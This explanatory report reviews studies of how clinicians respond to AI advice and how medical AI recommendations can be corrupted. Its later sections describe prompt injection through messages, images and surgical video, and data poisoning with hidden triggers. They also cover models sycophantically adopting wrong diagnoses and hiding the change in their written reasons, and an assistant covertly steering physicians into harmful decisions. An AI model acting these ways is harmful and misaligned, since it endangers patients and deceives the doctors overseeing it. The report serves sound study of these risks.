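Clinicians who follow wrong advice might still learn from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.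 The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

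Part of the explanation is that the physicians' choices made the labels look true. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the other 30, so about 19 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would see the "highly sensitive" patients doing better, as the AI had predicted. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered about 70% of the time whatever their label.

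This cannot explain the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing. The 118 physicians saw patients who recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so both groups did equally well however many received the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "less sensitive" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. They had ample evidence against it, since a typical physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover.

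The doctors' decision to follow the label is defensible, because the disease was invented, they had no other information about the patients, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues concede that it may have been sensible under such uncertainty. The final ratings are harder to defend, because they asked the doctors to judge what they had seen rather than decide what to do. The participants came from an online research panel and reported their own profession. Even so, they could learn from their decisions more easily than doctors can in practice, because they saw each result immediately. Doctors who relied on a wrong QRISK2 score would have had to wait up to ten years to see the outcome.

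### How often do clinicians give way?

The studies so far suggest that clinicians find wrong advice hard to resist, but others found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Overall, they did better with the AI. The researchers also counted how often an expert who had been right alone moved to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate, and put the rate at about 7%. They note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

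Time pressure made these reversals no more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could also measure partial influence. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more so under time pressure. An expert who never fully adopts the AI's estimate may therefore still absorb close to half of its error. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

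The 7% rate is much lower than the mammography figures, but it partly reflects how often the AI was wrong. A reversal can happen only if the expert was right, the AI was wrong and the expert then followed the AI. If the AI is seldom wrong, reversals will be rare even among people who always follow it. The choice of denominator can therefore change the rate a great deal, as an endoscopy study with unusually complete figures shows.

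Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, reanalysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. For 1,034 diagnoses, the researchers report whether the endoscopist was right without the AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the endoscopist was right with its help. Their counts can be arranged like this:

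| Endoscopist alone | AI | Diagnoses | Wrong with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 79 |

When the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong, the endoscopist switched to the wrong diagnosis in 20 of 70 cases (29%). Those 20 cases were also 2% of all diagnoses and 16% of the 122 diagnoses that changed, but only the 29% measures how well doctors resist bad advice. The paper's abstract uses the wrong denominator when it reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became wrong. The table shows that the 9% is 11 of the 122 changed diagnoses. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 became wrong, or about 4%.

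The table also shows that endoscopists often rejected correct advice. In the 240 cases where the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, the endoscopist accepted the correction only 86 times (36%). These doctors were only slightly more willing to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. In later interviews, they often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

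Under-reliance caused more of the endoscopists' errors than automation bias did. They were right in 69% of cases alone and 74% with the AI's help, while the AI was right in 85%. With its help, they reached the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases the AI got wrong, but went wrong in 19% of the cases it got right. Their review therefore raised the share of wrong diagnoses from 15% to about 26%, which weakens the case for human review as a safeguard. This doesn't establish that the endoscopists should have left the decision to the software, because the videos were selected, many showed cancer, and doctors who examine a real patient can move the camera and look again.

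Other studies conflict on how readily clinicians accept AI advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with help from an AI. The dermatologists relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, but they relied on it little overall and trusted their own judgement. In the 2026 paper's own study, by contrast, 59 nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 short cases, 10 with correct recommendations and 11 with incorrect ones. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

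Those participants had good reason to be careful. More than half of the advice was wrong, they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points for their choice. They also had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Before seeing the answer, they trusted the incorrect ones about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but that doubt was too weak to stop them from accepting many of the incorrect ones.

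The contrast with the dermatologists may be due to expertise. The dermatologists were specialists looking at the kind of images they see every day, whereas most of Choudhury's participants were nurses, and the cases concerned diagnosis and treatment. Most of the results fit two patterns, with the endoscopists a partial exception: advice has more influence on people who could not easily have answered the question themselves, and clinicians' doubts about advice are a weak guide to whether they will act on it.

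### When does wrong advice cancel the benefit?

A hospital might reasonably accept any harm from wrong advice if the benefit of right advice outweighs it. Whether it does depends on how often the software is wrong, and data from a study of X-rays allow a rough calculation.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants were each asked to say whether anything was abnormal in three examinations of injured arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. They answered first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The errors came from a real AI, which had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

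When the AI was right, the participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points between the first answer and the last. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8. Call the gain *g*, the loss *h* and the share of wrong advice *w*. The average change in accuracy is then

(1 − *w*)*g* − *wh*

The net effect of AI assistance is zero when the share of wrong recommendations, *w*, equals *g*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the gain from right advice and *h* is the loss from wrong advice. With *g* = 13.4 and *h* = 4.8, assistance does more harm than good only if more than about 74% of recommendations are wrong. This limit is lower for students, who gained about as much from right advice as the whole group did but lost twice as much from wrong advice.

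This gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and gaining one, but in medicine the two often don't matter equally. Missing a fracture may matter much more than finding one a day earlier with the AI's help. If each harm counts *k* times as much as a gain, the limit becomes *g*/(*g* + *kh*). The last column below uses *k* = 10, an arbitrary but not extreme choice.

| Group | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Limit on wrong advice | Limit if harms count tenfold |
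|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% | 22% |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% | 12% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 77% | 25% |

The AI in the study was wrong on 43% of examinations. That is below all three limits in the fourth column but far above every limit in the last column. Both students and radiographers improved on average. Whether this AI was worth having therefore depends almost entirely on how much more a harm should count than a gain, which the experiment could not measure.

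The inputs are also uncertain. The improvement with right advice was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues do not report a significant loss with wrong advice, so the true loss could be close to zero or much larger than 4.8. Without help, participants answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers suggest that unsuitable screens contributed to this low accuracy, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone.

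Such a low starting point makes the AI look better than it would with skilled readers, because people who are often wrong have plenty of room to improve and relatively few correct answers to lose. A hypothetical group of specialists who are right 95% of the time without help could gain at most five points of accuracy from right advice. If wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points, the AI can be wrong at most 20% of the time before it does more harm than good, or about 2.4% of the time if harms count tenfold. Software that would clearly help students on a night shift could easily make these specialists less accurate.

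The formula also assumes that *g* and *h* stay the same as *w* changes, but they probably do not. Rainey's participants saw an AI that was often wrong, and their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study. People check reliable software less carefully, so the harm from each of its rare errors might exceed 4.8 points. The calculation leaves out the time that assistance saves and any skill that clinicians lose by depending on it.

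Finally, the averages don't show which patients receive the wrong advice. An AI tends to fail on unusual patients, for whom a wrong decision may be most dangerous. The problem is worse with an attacker, who can target a single patient. A system that is wrong in one case out of 10,000 would pass every test in the table, but that one error could still kill the targeted patient.

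## How can false data or an attack corrupt a recommendation before it is displayed?

In most of the experiments on clinicians, the researchers chose or wrote the wrong advice themselves. In a hospital, wrong advice can come from a software fault, as with QRISK2, or a commercial deal, as with Practice Fusion. AI models that learn from data and read free text can also be made to give wrong advice in other ways. The table applies four of these to Ellen Marsh, the invented patient with chest tightness.

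| Route | How it could happen to Mrs Marsh | Who needs access to what | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| False details in the patient's information | Her record wrongly lists a recent normal heart scan | Anyone who can write in the record, by accident or on purpose | A sensible summary that agrees with the record |
| The clinician's own wrong suggestion | The doctor asks whether this is indigestion, and the model agrees | Nobody except the doctor | What looks like a second opinion |
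| Prompt injection | A referral letter contains hidden text that the model treats as an instruction | Someone who can change a text or image that the model reads | An ordinary letter and a plausible answer |
| Data poisoning | Altered training examples have taught the model to underestimate risk in patients like her | Someone who can add to or change the training data | A model that works well for nearly everyone else |

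Most of the evidence on these routes shows only that researchers can corrupt a model in a test. It does not establish the stronger claims that someone can corrupt a product in clinical use, which has its own filters and access controls, or that a patient has been harmed this way.

### False details in the patient's information

A model that summarises a record usually cannot detect a false entry, just as the risk model could not detect that Mrs Marsh's troponin result came from another patient's blood. To test how well models detect false information, researchers therefore have to plant details that a well-informed reader could recognise as false.

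In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. They tested six models on 300 cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). The researchers counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented term, for instance by explaining how to treat the non-existent disease.

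This happened in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Omar and colleagues report that the average fell from 66% to 44% with a one-line caution that some of the information might be wrong. The rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random did not help significantly. In Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, one of the researchers says the caution cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the one-third drop in the average.

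These rates do not measure how often a false record misleads a model in practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, classes this test as one that does not mimic real use. Invented terms are also easier to catch than most real errors. A doctor who has never heard of a disease can look it up, but has no such reason to question a real diagnosis in the wrong patient's record.

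In a later study with more realistic material, the same group gave nine models more than a million prompts and found that the models can repeat false medical claims that appear in hospital notes (Mount Sinai, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, 2026). Some of the notes were real discharge summaries to which the team had added one fabricated recommendation. One of the researchers told HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, that models tend to treat confident clinical language as true.

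False data can corrupt a recommendation without an attack. For example, any later tool that used the London patient's record could have repeated the false diabetes diagnosis in it.

### The clinician's own wrong suggestion

Doctors often include an opinion in their questions to a model. The model's answer may then match that opinion even when the opinion is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. They attribute it partly to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful.

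In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. Fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (used in January 2026). They turned each multiple-choice question into a conversation. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the next message suggested another wrong answer, and the model had to keep its choice or switch. This continued until the model switched or the wrong answers ran out.

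Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among four or five, so the models did well at the start. But each new suggestion gave them another chance to choose wrongly. If a model makes the right choice 95% of the time at each of four steps, it ends with the right answer only 81% of the time. On each set of questions, at least 14 of the 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points.

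The models were worse at defending a refusal than a right answer. In another version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model had to say "none of the above" and stick to it. The average loss on the licensing-style questions was then 32.4 points. On difficult cases from JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when defending a right answer and 29.5 when defending a refusal. GPT-4o lost 16.8 and 50 points, respectively.

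A model that revises its answer is useful if it does so more often for right suggestions than for wrong ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by suggesting the right answer after a model had correctly rejected a wrong one. Models often accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, which was as high as 50%. The total losses probably overstate those in an ordinary consultation, because no real doctor would propose every wrong diagnosis in turn. The failure to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones is more worrying, because a single suggestion is enough to cause it.

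Who makes the suggestion also matters. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, March 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 cases involving the mouth and jaw, half of which included an image. Each model received every case in three separate sessions, once without a hint, once with a plausible wrong diagnosis, and once with the same wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist radiologist.

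The models were right in 58.8% of cases without a hint and 35.5% when a specialist supposedly favoured the wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3 was the most accurate without a hint, at 65%, but fell to 32.5% with the specialist's supposed opinion. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell the least and was the highest under that condition, at 44%. The odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were almost three times as high with the specialist's name as without it. When given the specialist's supposed opinion, the models rated their confidence about as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so a doctor could not have used those ratings to pick out the wrong answers.

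Some deference to a specialist is reasonable, since specialists are usually right about their own field. The experiment never tested a correct suggestion from the specialist, so it didn't measure how much the same deference would help. The researchers also left the models' extended reasoning modes off, and using them might have changed the results. Other estimates vary widely. Geduk and colleagues cite a study of five leading models and 200 clinical cases in which the overall rate of sycophancy was only 7.1%. The models in that study gave way most to vulnerable users, such as a medical student.

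This route weakens the usual argument for human review, which depends on people and software making different mistakes. If the model repeats the doctor's mistake, neither can correct the other, and the matching recommendation may make the doctor more certain.

### False findings from other software

Some newer systems are agents, in which a language model calls other programs, such as an image analyser, and uses their results. If one of those programs returns a wrong result, the model is using false data, and the doctor may see only the final answer.

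*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot of this, run in August 2026 with four Claude models. Each model first answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images from the image alone. The researchers then gave it a false finding. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call. In another, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

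| Model | Right answers at first | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newest models resisted the tool much better than the oldest, but all four usually deferred to the radiologist. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's team, by contrast, the stated source of the advice made no detectable difference to doctors' accuracy. Roy's team had expected the same result for the models.

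The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The tool's finding arrived as structured data and only if the model asked for it, whereas the radiologist's opinion appeared in the conversation unasked. The models may therefore have responded to the form of the message as much as to its source. Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so the tool could not have misled it in those. The team planned to test 251 questions but stopped at 20, which makes every percentage very uncertain.

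Opus 5's resistance is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was largely ignoring the tool. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. Ignoring the tool protects the model from a faulty image analyser, but it also means the model gets little benefit from a good one.

When the models accepted a false opinion, their written reasons almost never mentioned the disagreement. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm on a chest image as normally curved. After receiving the false opinion, it wrote that the normal curve was missing and that this agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second answer would think the model had found the abnormality in the image.

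### Prompt injection

An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's documents as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information about the patient. An attacker can exploit this directly, by changing the user's message, or indirectly, by placing an instruction in a document that the system later retrieves.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested direct injection in simulated patient-chatbot conversations. Their main experiment used three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers ran each of 12 medical scenarios three times per model with an attack and three times without. The injected text either adapted a harmful suggestion to the patient's situation or supported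 it with made-up research and guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model then recommended the unsafe treatment.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), including every conversation with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. Without an attack, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in four of 108 conversations. Five clinicians had graded the scenarios by how much harm the advice could do.

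| Potential harm | Examples of the unsafe advice | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for diabetes or high blood pressure | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng for cancer; oxycodone, an opioid, for a bad cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy; oxycodone for a headache | 42 of 45 |

The paper's text gives the last two counts in the opposite order. The order shown here is the only one that fits the paper's list of four high-harm and five extremely high-harm scenarios, with nine attacks on each.

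The attacks succeeded in all 45 conversations about ginseng, all nine about a dangerous combination of an opioid and an antidepressant, 33 of 36 about other opioid prescriptions, and 15 of 18 about harmful drugs in pregnancy. All three failures in the pregnancy group came from Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide. The bad advice was still present two messages later, after a question about safety, in 75 of the 108 conversations.

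In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models. They simulated malicious code in the user's web browser that altered the message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Fifteen attempts at one scenario can't establish a general rate, but they show that the attack can work on larger models.

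In an attack like this, the user would see the question as typed, with no sign that the model had received something else. The attacker could do this through a compromised browser extension, without entering the hospital's own systems. Almost any doctor would recognise the most alarming result, a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant woman, as a mistake. Advice to try an opioid for severe pain would attract less suspicion, and Lee and colleagues note that injected advice of this kind is hard to distinguish from a model's normal behaviour. No clinician reviewed the answers during the experiment, so it does not show how physicians would respond to an assistant with covert instructions.

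### Instructions hidden in images

Many models also read text inside images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models from 2024 on images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. The images included scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, either in the prompt or in the image.

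GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Tiny or faint lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering worked less well on the Claude models, possibly because they often failed to read it.

Hospitals receive many images from outside, on discs or through shared servers, so someone at an external clinic could alter a file before it came under the hospital's security. The data may also be exposed when the hospital sends it to the company that runs the model. A radiologist who opened the image would see the cancer but would probably miss the lettering. The danger is greatest when nobody opens the image, for example if a hospital uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist reads first.

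Surgeons look at the images constantly, but they have less time to think about a wrong answer. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short videos of operations and endoscopies. The tasks included finding bleeding, polyps and forgotten surgical sponges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, was right in 80% of cases without an attack, 45% when misleading text was added to the prompt and 50% when it appeared throughout the video. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 21% with the prompt attack and 24% with the video attack. Text that appeared only briefly in the video reduced accuracy less.

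A false message that there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's bleeding detection rate from 100% to 77%, and o4-mini-high's from 80% to 50%. A false message that there was bleeding made models report it in clips that had none. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly recognised 70% of the clips without bleeding before the attack and 3% during it. These results come from ten clips with bleeding and ten without.

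The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before reaching a conclusion. The attack corrupted these assessments too, especially those of flow and quantity, so the models' explanations tended to support the wrong conclusion. An attacker would need access to the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model. Tampering there could produce a false reading while the surgeon's own monitor still showed the unaltered image.

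### Why obedience and harm need separate measures

An attack's success rate does not measure how much it could harm patients. The 94.4% rate counts a recommendation of ginseng for diabetes and a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy as one success each. In other tests, the difference in harm is even greater. If a model follows an injected instruction to cite a certain journal, the attack has fully succeeded, but the patient may not be harmed. Another model might ignore most of an injected instruction and still copy a tenfold overdose from it. Counting the instructions each model followed would rank the first failure as worse.

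*MPIB*, a benchmark for medical prompt injection (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), grades each answer from 0 to 4 according to the clinical harm it could cause. It reports the share of attacks that lead to at least moderate harm (grade 2 or above) and the share that lead to serious harm (grade 3 or above). It calls the first figure the "attack success rate", which is misleading because the figure does not measure whether the model followed the injected instructions. A full account would also need to report how often the model followed them.

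Two models can give harmful answers equally often but differ greatly in how often those answers are seriously harmful. When the injected text was in a retrieved document, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B each gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4% of 64 attacks. The Qwen model gave a seriously harmful answer in one attack (1.6%), while the Llama model did so in 24 (37.5%). A hospital that compared only the rates of at least moderate harm would think the two models equally safe.

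Direct attacks were more dangerous. Each of the 13 models in the benchmark gave seriously harmful answers to between 64.2% and 98.5% of them. Medical training did not reliably protect models. MMed-Llama-3-8B, which was adapted for medicine, had the highest rate of serious harm from retrieved documents, at 64.1%. The models are mostly open-weight ones from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

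Another LLM graded the answers, and about 27% of its verdicts were unreadable. The researchers counted those as unsafe, which is cautious but may have inflated some of the rates. They also placed the corrupted document directly in the model's input, so the results show what could happen after an attacker had got the document into a hospital's library and the search software had selected it. The doctor might then see only an answer that cites an apparently genuine guideline.

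### Data poisoning

Unlike prompt injection, which affects a model while it is in use, data poisoning affects what the model learns, so the fault remains after the attacker has gone. A common form trains the model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small visual mark or a certain phrase. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault because they rarely contain the trigger.

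*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) reviews 41 security studies and describes eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare. In the laboratory studies, 100 to 500 altered examples were typically enough to plant a fault that appeared in at least 60% of cases containing its trigger. Attacks on image classifiers succeeded 70% to 95% of the time, although many of those experiments used everyday photographs instead of medical images.

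The number of altered examples mattered more than their share of the data. Abtahi attributes this to repetition. Training usually goes through the data several times, so over three to five passes, 250 altered examples affect the model 750 to 1,250 times, no matter how many clean examples there are. This explanation is plausible because clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. In a set of a million images, 250 are 0.025%, far too few for a routine quality check to detect.

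The paper moves between these experiments and its own projections, and the two deserve different degrees of trust.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 altered examples can plant a hidden fault | Laboratory experiments, many with non-medical data |
| A larger training set does not dilute the attack | Laboratory experiments |
| Hospital staff could insert the examples during routine work | Argument from how hospitals collect data |
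| Discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months, or longer | The author's estimate |
| An attack on one supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Hypothetical scenario, medium confidence |
| People posing as patients could corrupt the records that later train a model | Hypothetical scenario, low confidence and no precedent |

The paper defines "high" confidence as direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. None of its eight scenarios has high confidence; five have medium and three have low. One passage includes the discovery times among the "empirical findings", but the methods describe them as expert judgement.

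The claim about hospital staff also needs qualifying, because researchers in the experiments put the altered examples straight into the training set. A radiology technician can add an image to the hospital's archive, but developers must then select that image and give it the label the attacker wants. A person who prepares the training data, or who rates a model's answers during training, would find the attack much easier.

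In two experiments, researchers corrupted medical language models with false information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes work by Alber and colleagues, who made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. According to that review, harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard tests stayed the same. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a finished model by changing 1.1% of its internal numerical values, without reducing its performance on other tasks. This attack requires access to the model file, which a supplier's employee might have but an ordinary hospital user would not.

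A doctor would have good reason to trust a poisoned model, because it would have passed the hospital's tests and would be right about most patients. If the trigger were a trait shared by one group of patients, such as age or ethnicity, the errors could look like the common result of training a model on too few patients from that group.

### From tests to products and patients

The evidence about products is strongest for corruption that doesn't require an attacker. Geduk's team typed its questions into the public websites of five commercial chatbots, so the misleading suggestions changed the answers of products in use at the time. These were general chatbots, not decision support that a hospital had installed and configured. The prompt injection experiments also used commercial models, but the researchers supplied the altered messages, images or videos themselves and did not have to get past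 a hospital's defences.

A bad recommendation from a deployed product does not prove an attack, because the product can also fail without any manipulation. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. The test found that ChatGPT Health may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

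No patients received care based on the manipulated answers in these experiments, and Abtahi states that his scenarios are not documented incidents. This leaves open whether an attack has ever harmed a patient, and a real case could be hard to recognise. If hidden text in Mrs Marsh's referral letter led a model to rate her "low risk", an investigator would need a copy of everything the model had received, including the text that never appeared on the doctor's screen, to distinguish the attack from an ordinary model error.

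## Can an AI assistant steer doctors towards harmful choices without their noticing?

In an experiment published in October 2026, an AI assistant with a hidden harmful aim led most of the doctors into at least one harmful decision, and almost none of them suspected it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of serious brain injuries and similar conditions, and the cases came from that field. The assistant pursued its aim throughout the conversation, whereas in Qazi's trial researchers had inserted separate errors into an assistant's answers.

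### What the physicians decided

The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the assistant's help. Experts had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. The aligned assistant was instructed to guide physicians towards correct options, and the adversarial assistant towards harmful ones. The physicians did not know about either set of instructions.

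The results cover 2,485 targeted decision points, at which the assistant was promoting a particular option. That is about 11 per physician.

| Outcome | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Even when physicians using the adversarial assistant avoided the harmful option, they chose the correct one only about half the time, compared with 85% of the time with the aligned assistant.

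Every physician in this comparison had an AI assistant. The 83% therefore includes any help from the aligned assistant, and the drop to 25% overstates what physicians would lose by going from no assistant to an adversarial one. This is less of a problem for the rise in harmful decisions. Even if unaided physicians would have chosen the harmful option 10% of the time, which seems high for specialists, the adversarial assistant would still have added 39 percentage points.

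Some physicians were probably easier to mislead than others. If the decision points were evenly divided between the two assistants, each physician faced five or six with the adversarial one. If each of those had independently carried a 49% chance of a harmful decision, only about six of the 225 physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some physicians may have been better at resisting, or the decisions within a case may have depended on each other, so that a physician who got the diagnosis right was then hard to mislead about treatment.

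Experience does not seem to explain the difference, since Barrit and colleagues found that it gave no clear protection. This is surprising because in the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, also describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning. People with more clinical training were much less swayed by its wrong explanations, though they were still somewhat affected. Both findings could be true if training protects doctors compared with the public, while extra years of practice make little difference among specialists.

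### What they noticed

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Some may have had doubts they didn't think worth reporting. The other 49 reported something unusual, but perhaps noticed it only after making a harmful decision.

Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. That number may matter more than the 49, because a doctor who suspects a hidden aim has reason to distrust all the assistant's earlier answers too, and to warn colleagues. Doctors who take an odd answer for an ordinary AI mistake will correct it and keep using the assistant, as some GPs probably did with odd QRISK2 scores.

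### Why a conversation may differ from a wrong label

Barrit and colleagues did not compare the assistant with a fixed recommendation, so any explanation of why the conversation was so effective is interpretation. One plausible reason is that an assistant can respond to a doctor's doubts. Suppose Ellen Marsh's doctor sees "low risk" on the screen and then notices her raised troponin. With only the label, the doctor has to resolve the conflict alone. A conversational assistant could suggest a harmless cause for the raised result, and the doctor might then dismiss the best evidence that the advice was wrong.

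An AI assistant can also spread bad advice over several decisions in a conversation. A doctor who has accepted a diagnosis of indigestion will judge the next suggestion against it, so sending Mrs Marsh home with an antacid looks sensible. Each step is consistent with the one before it, so the doctor would have to go back to the original evidence to find the error.

A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, allows a rough comparison with an AI system that was imperfect but had no harmful aim. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who saw the system's simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have given 31.8%. Even if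 they accepted all the good advice, they must have chosen the best treatment in at least 36% of the decisions where the advice was poor. That is better than the 25% with the adversarial assistant, but the cases and definitions differed. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of a harmful aim.

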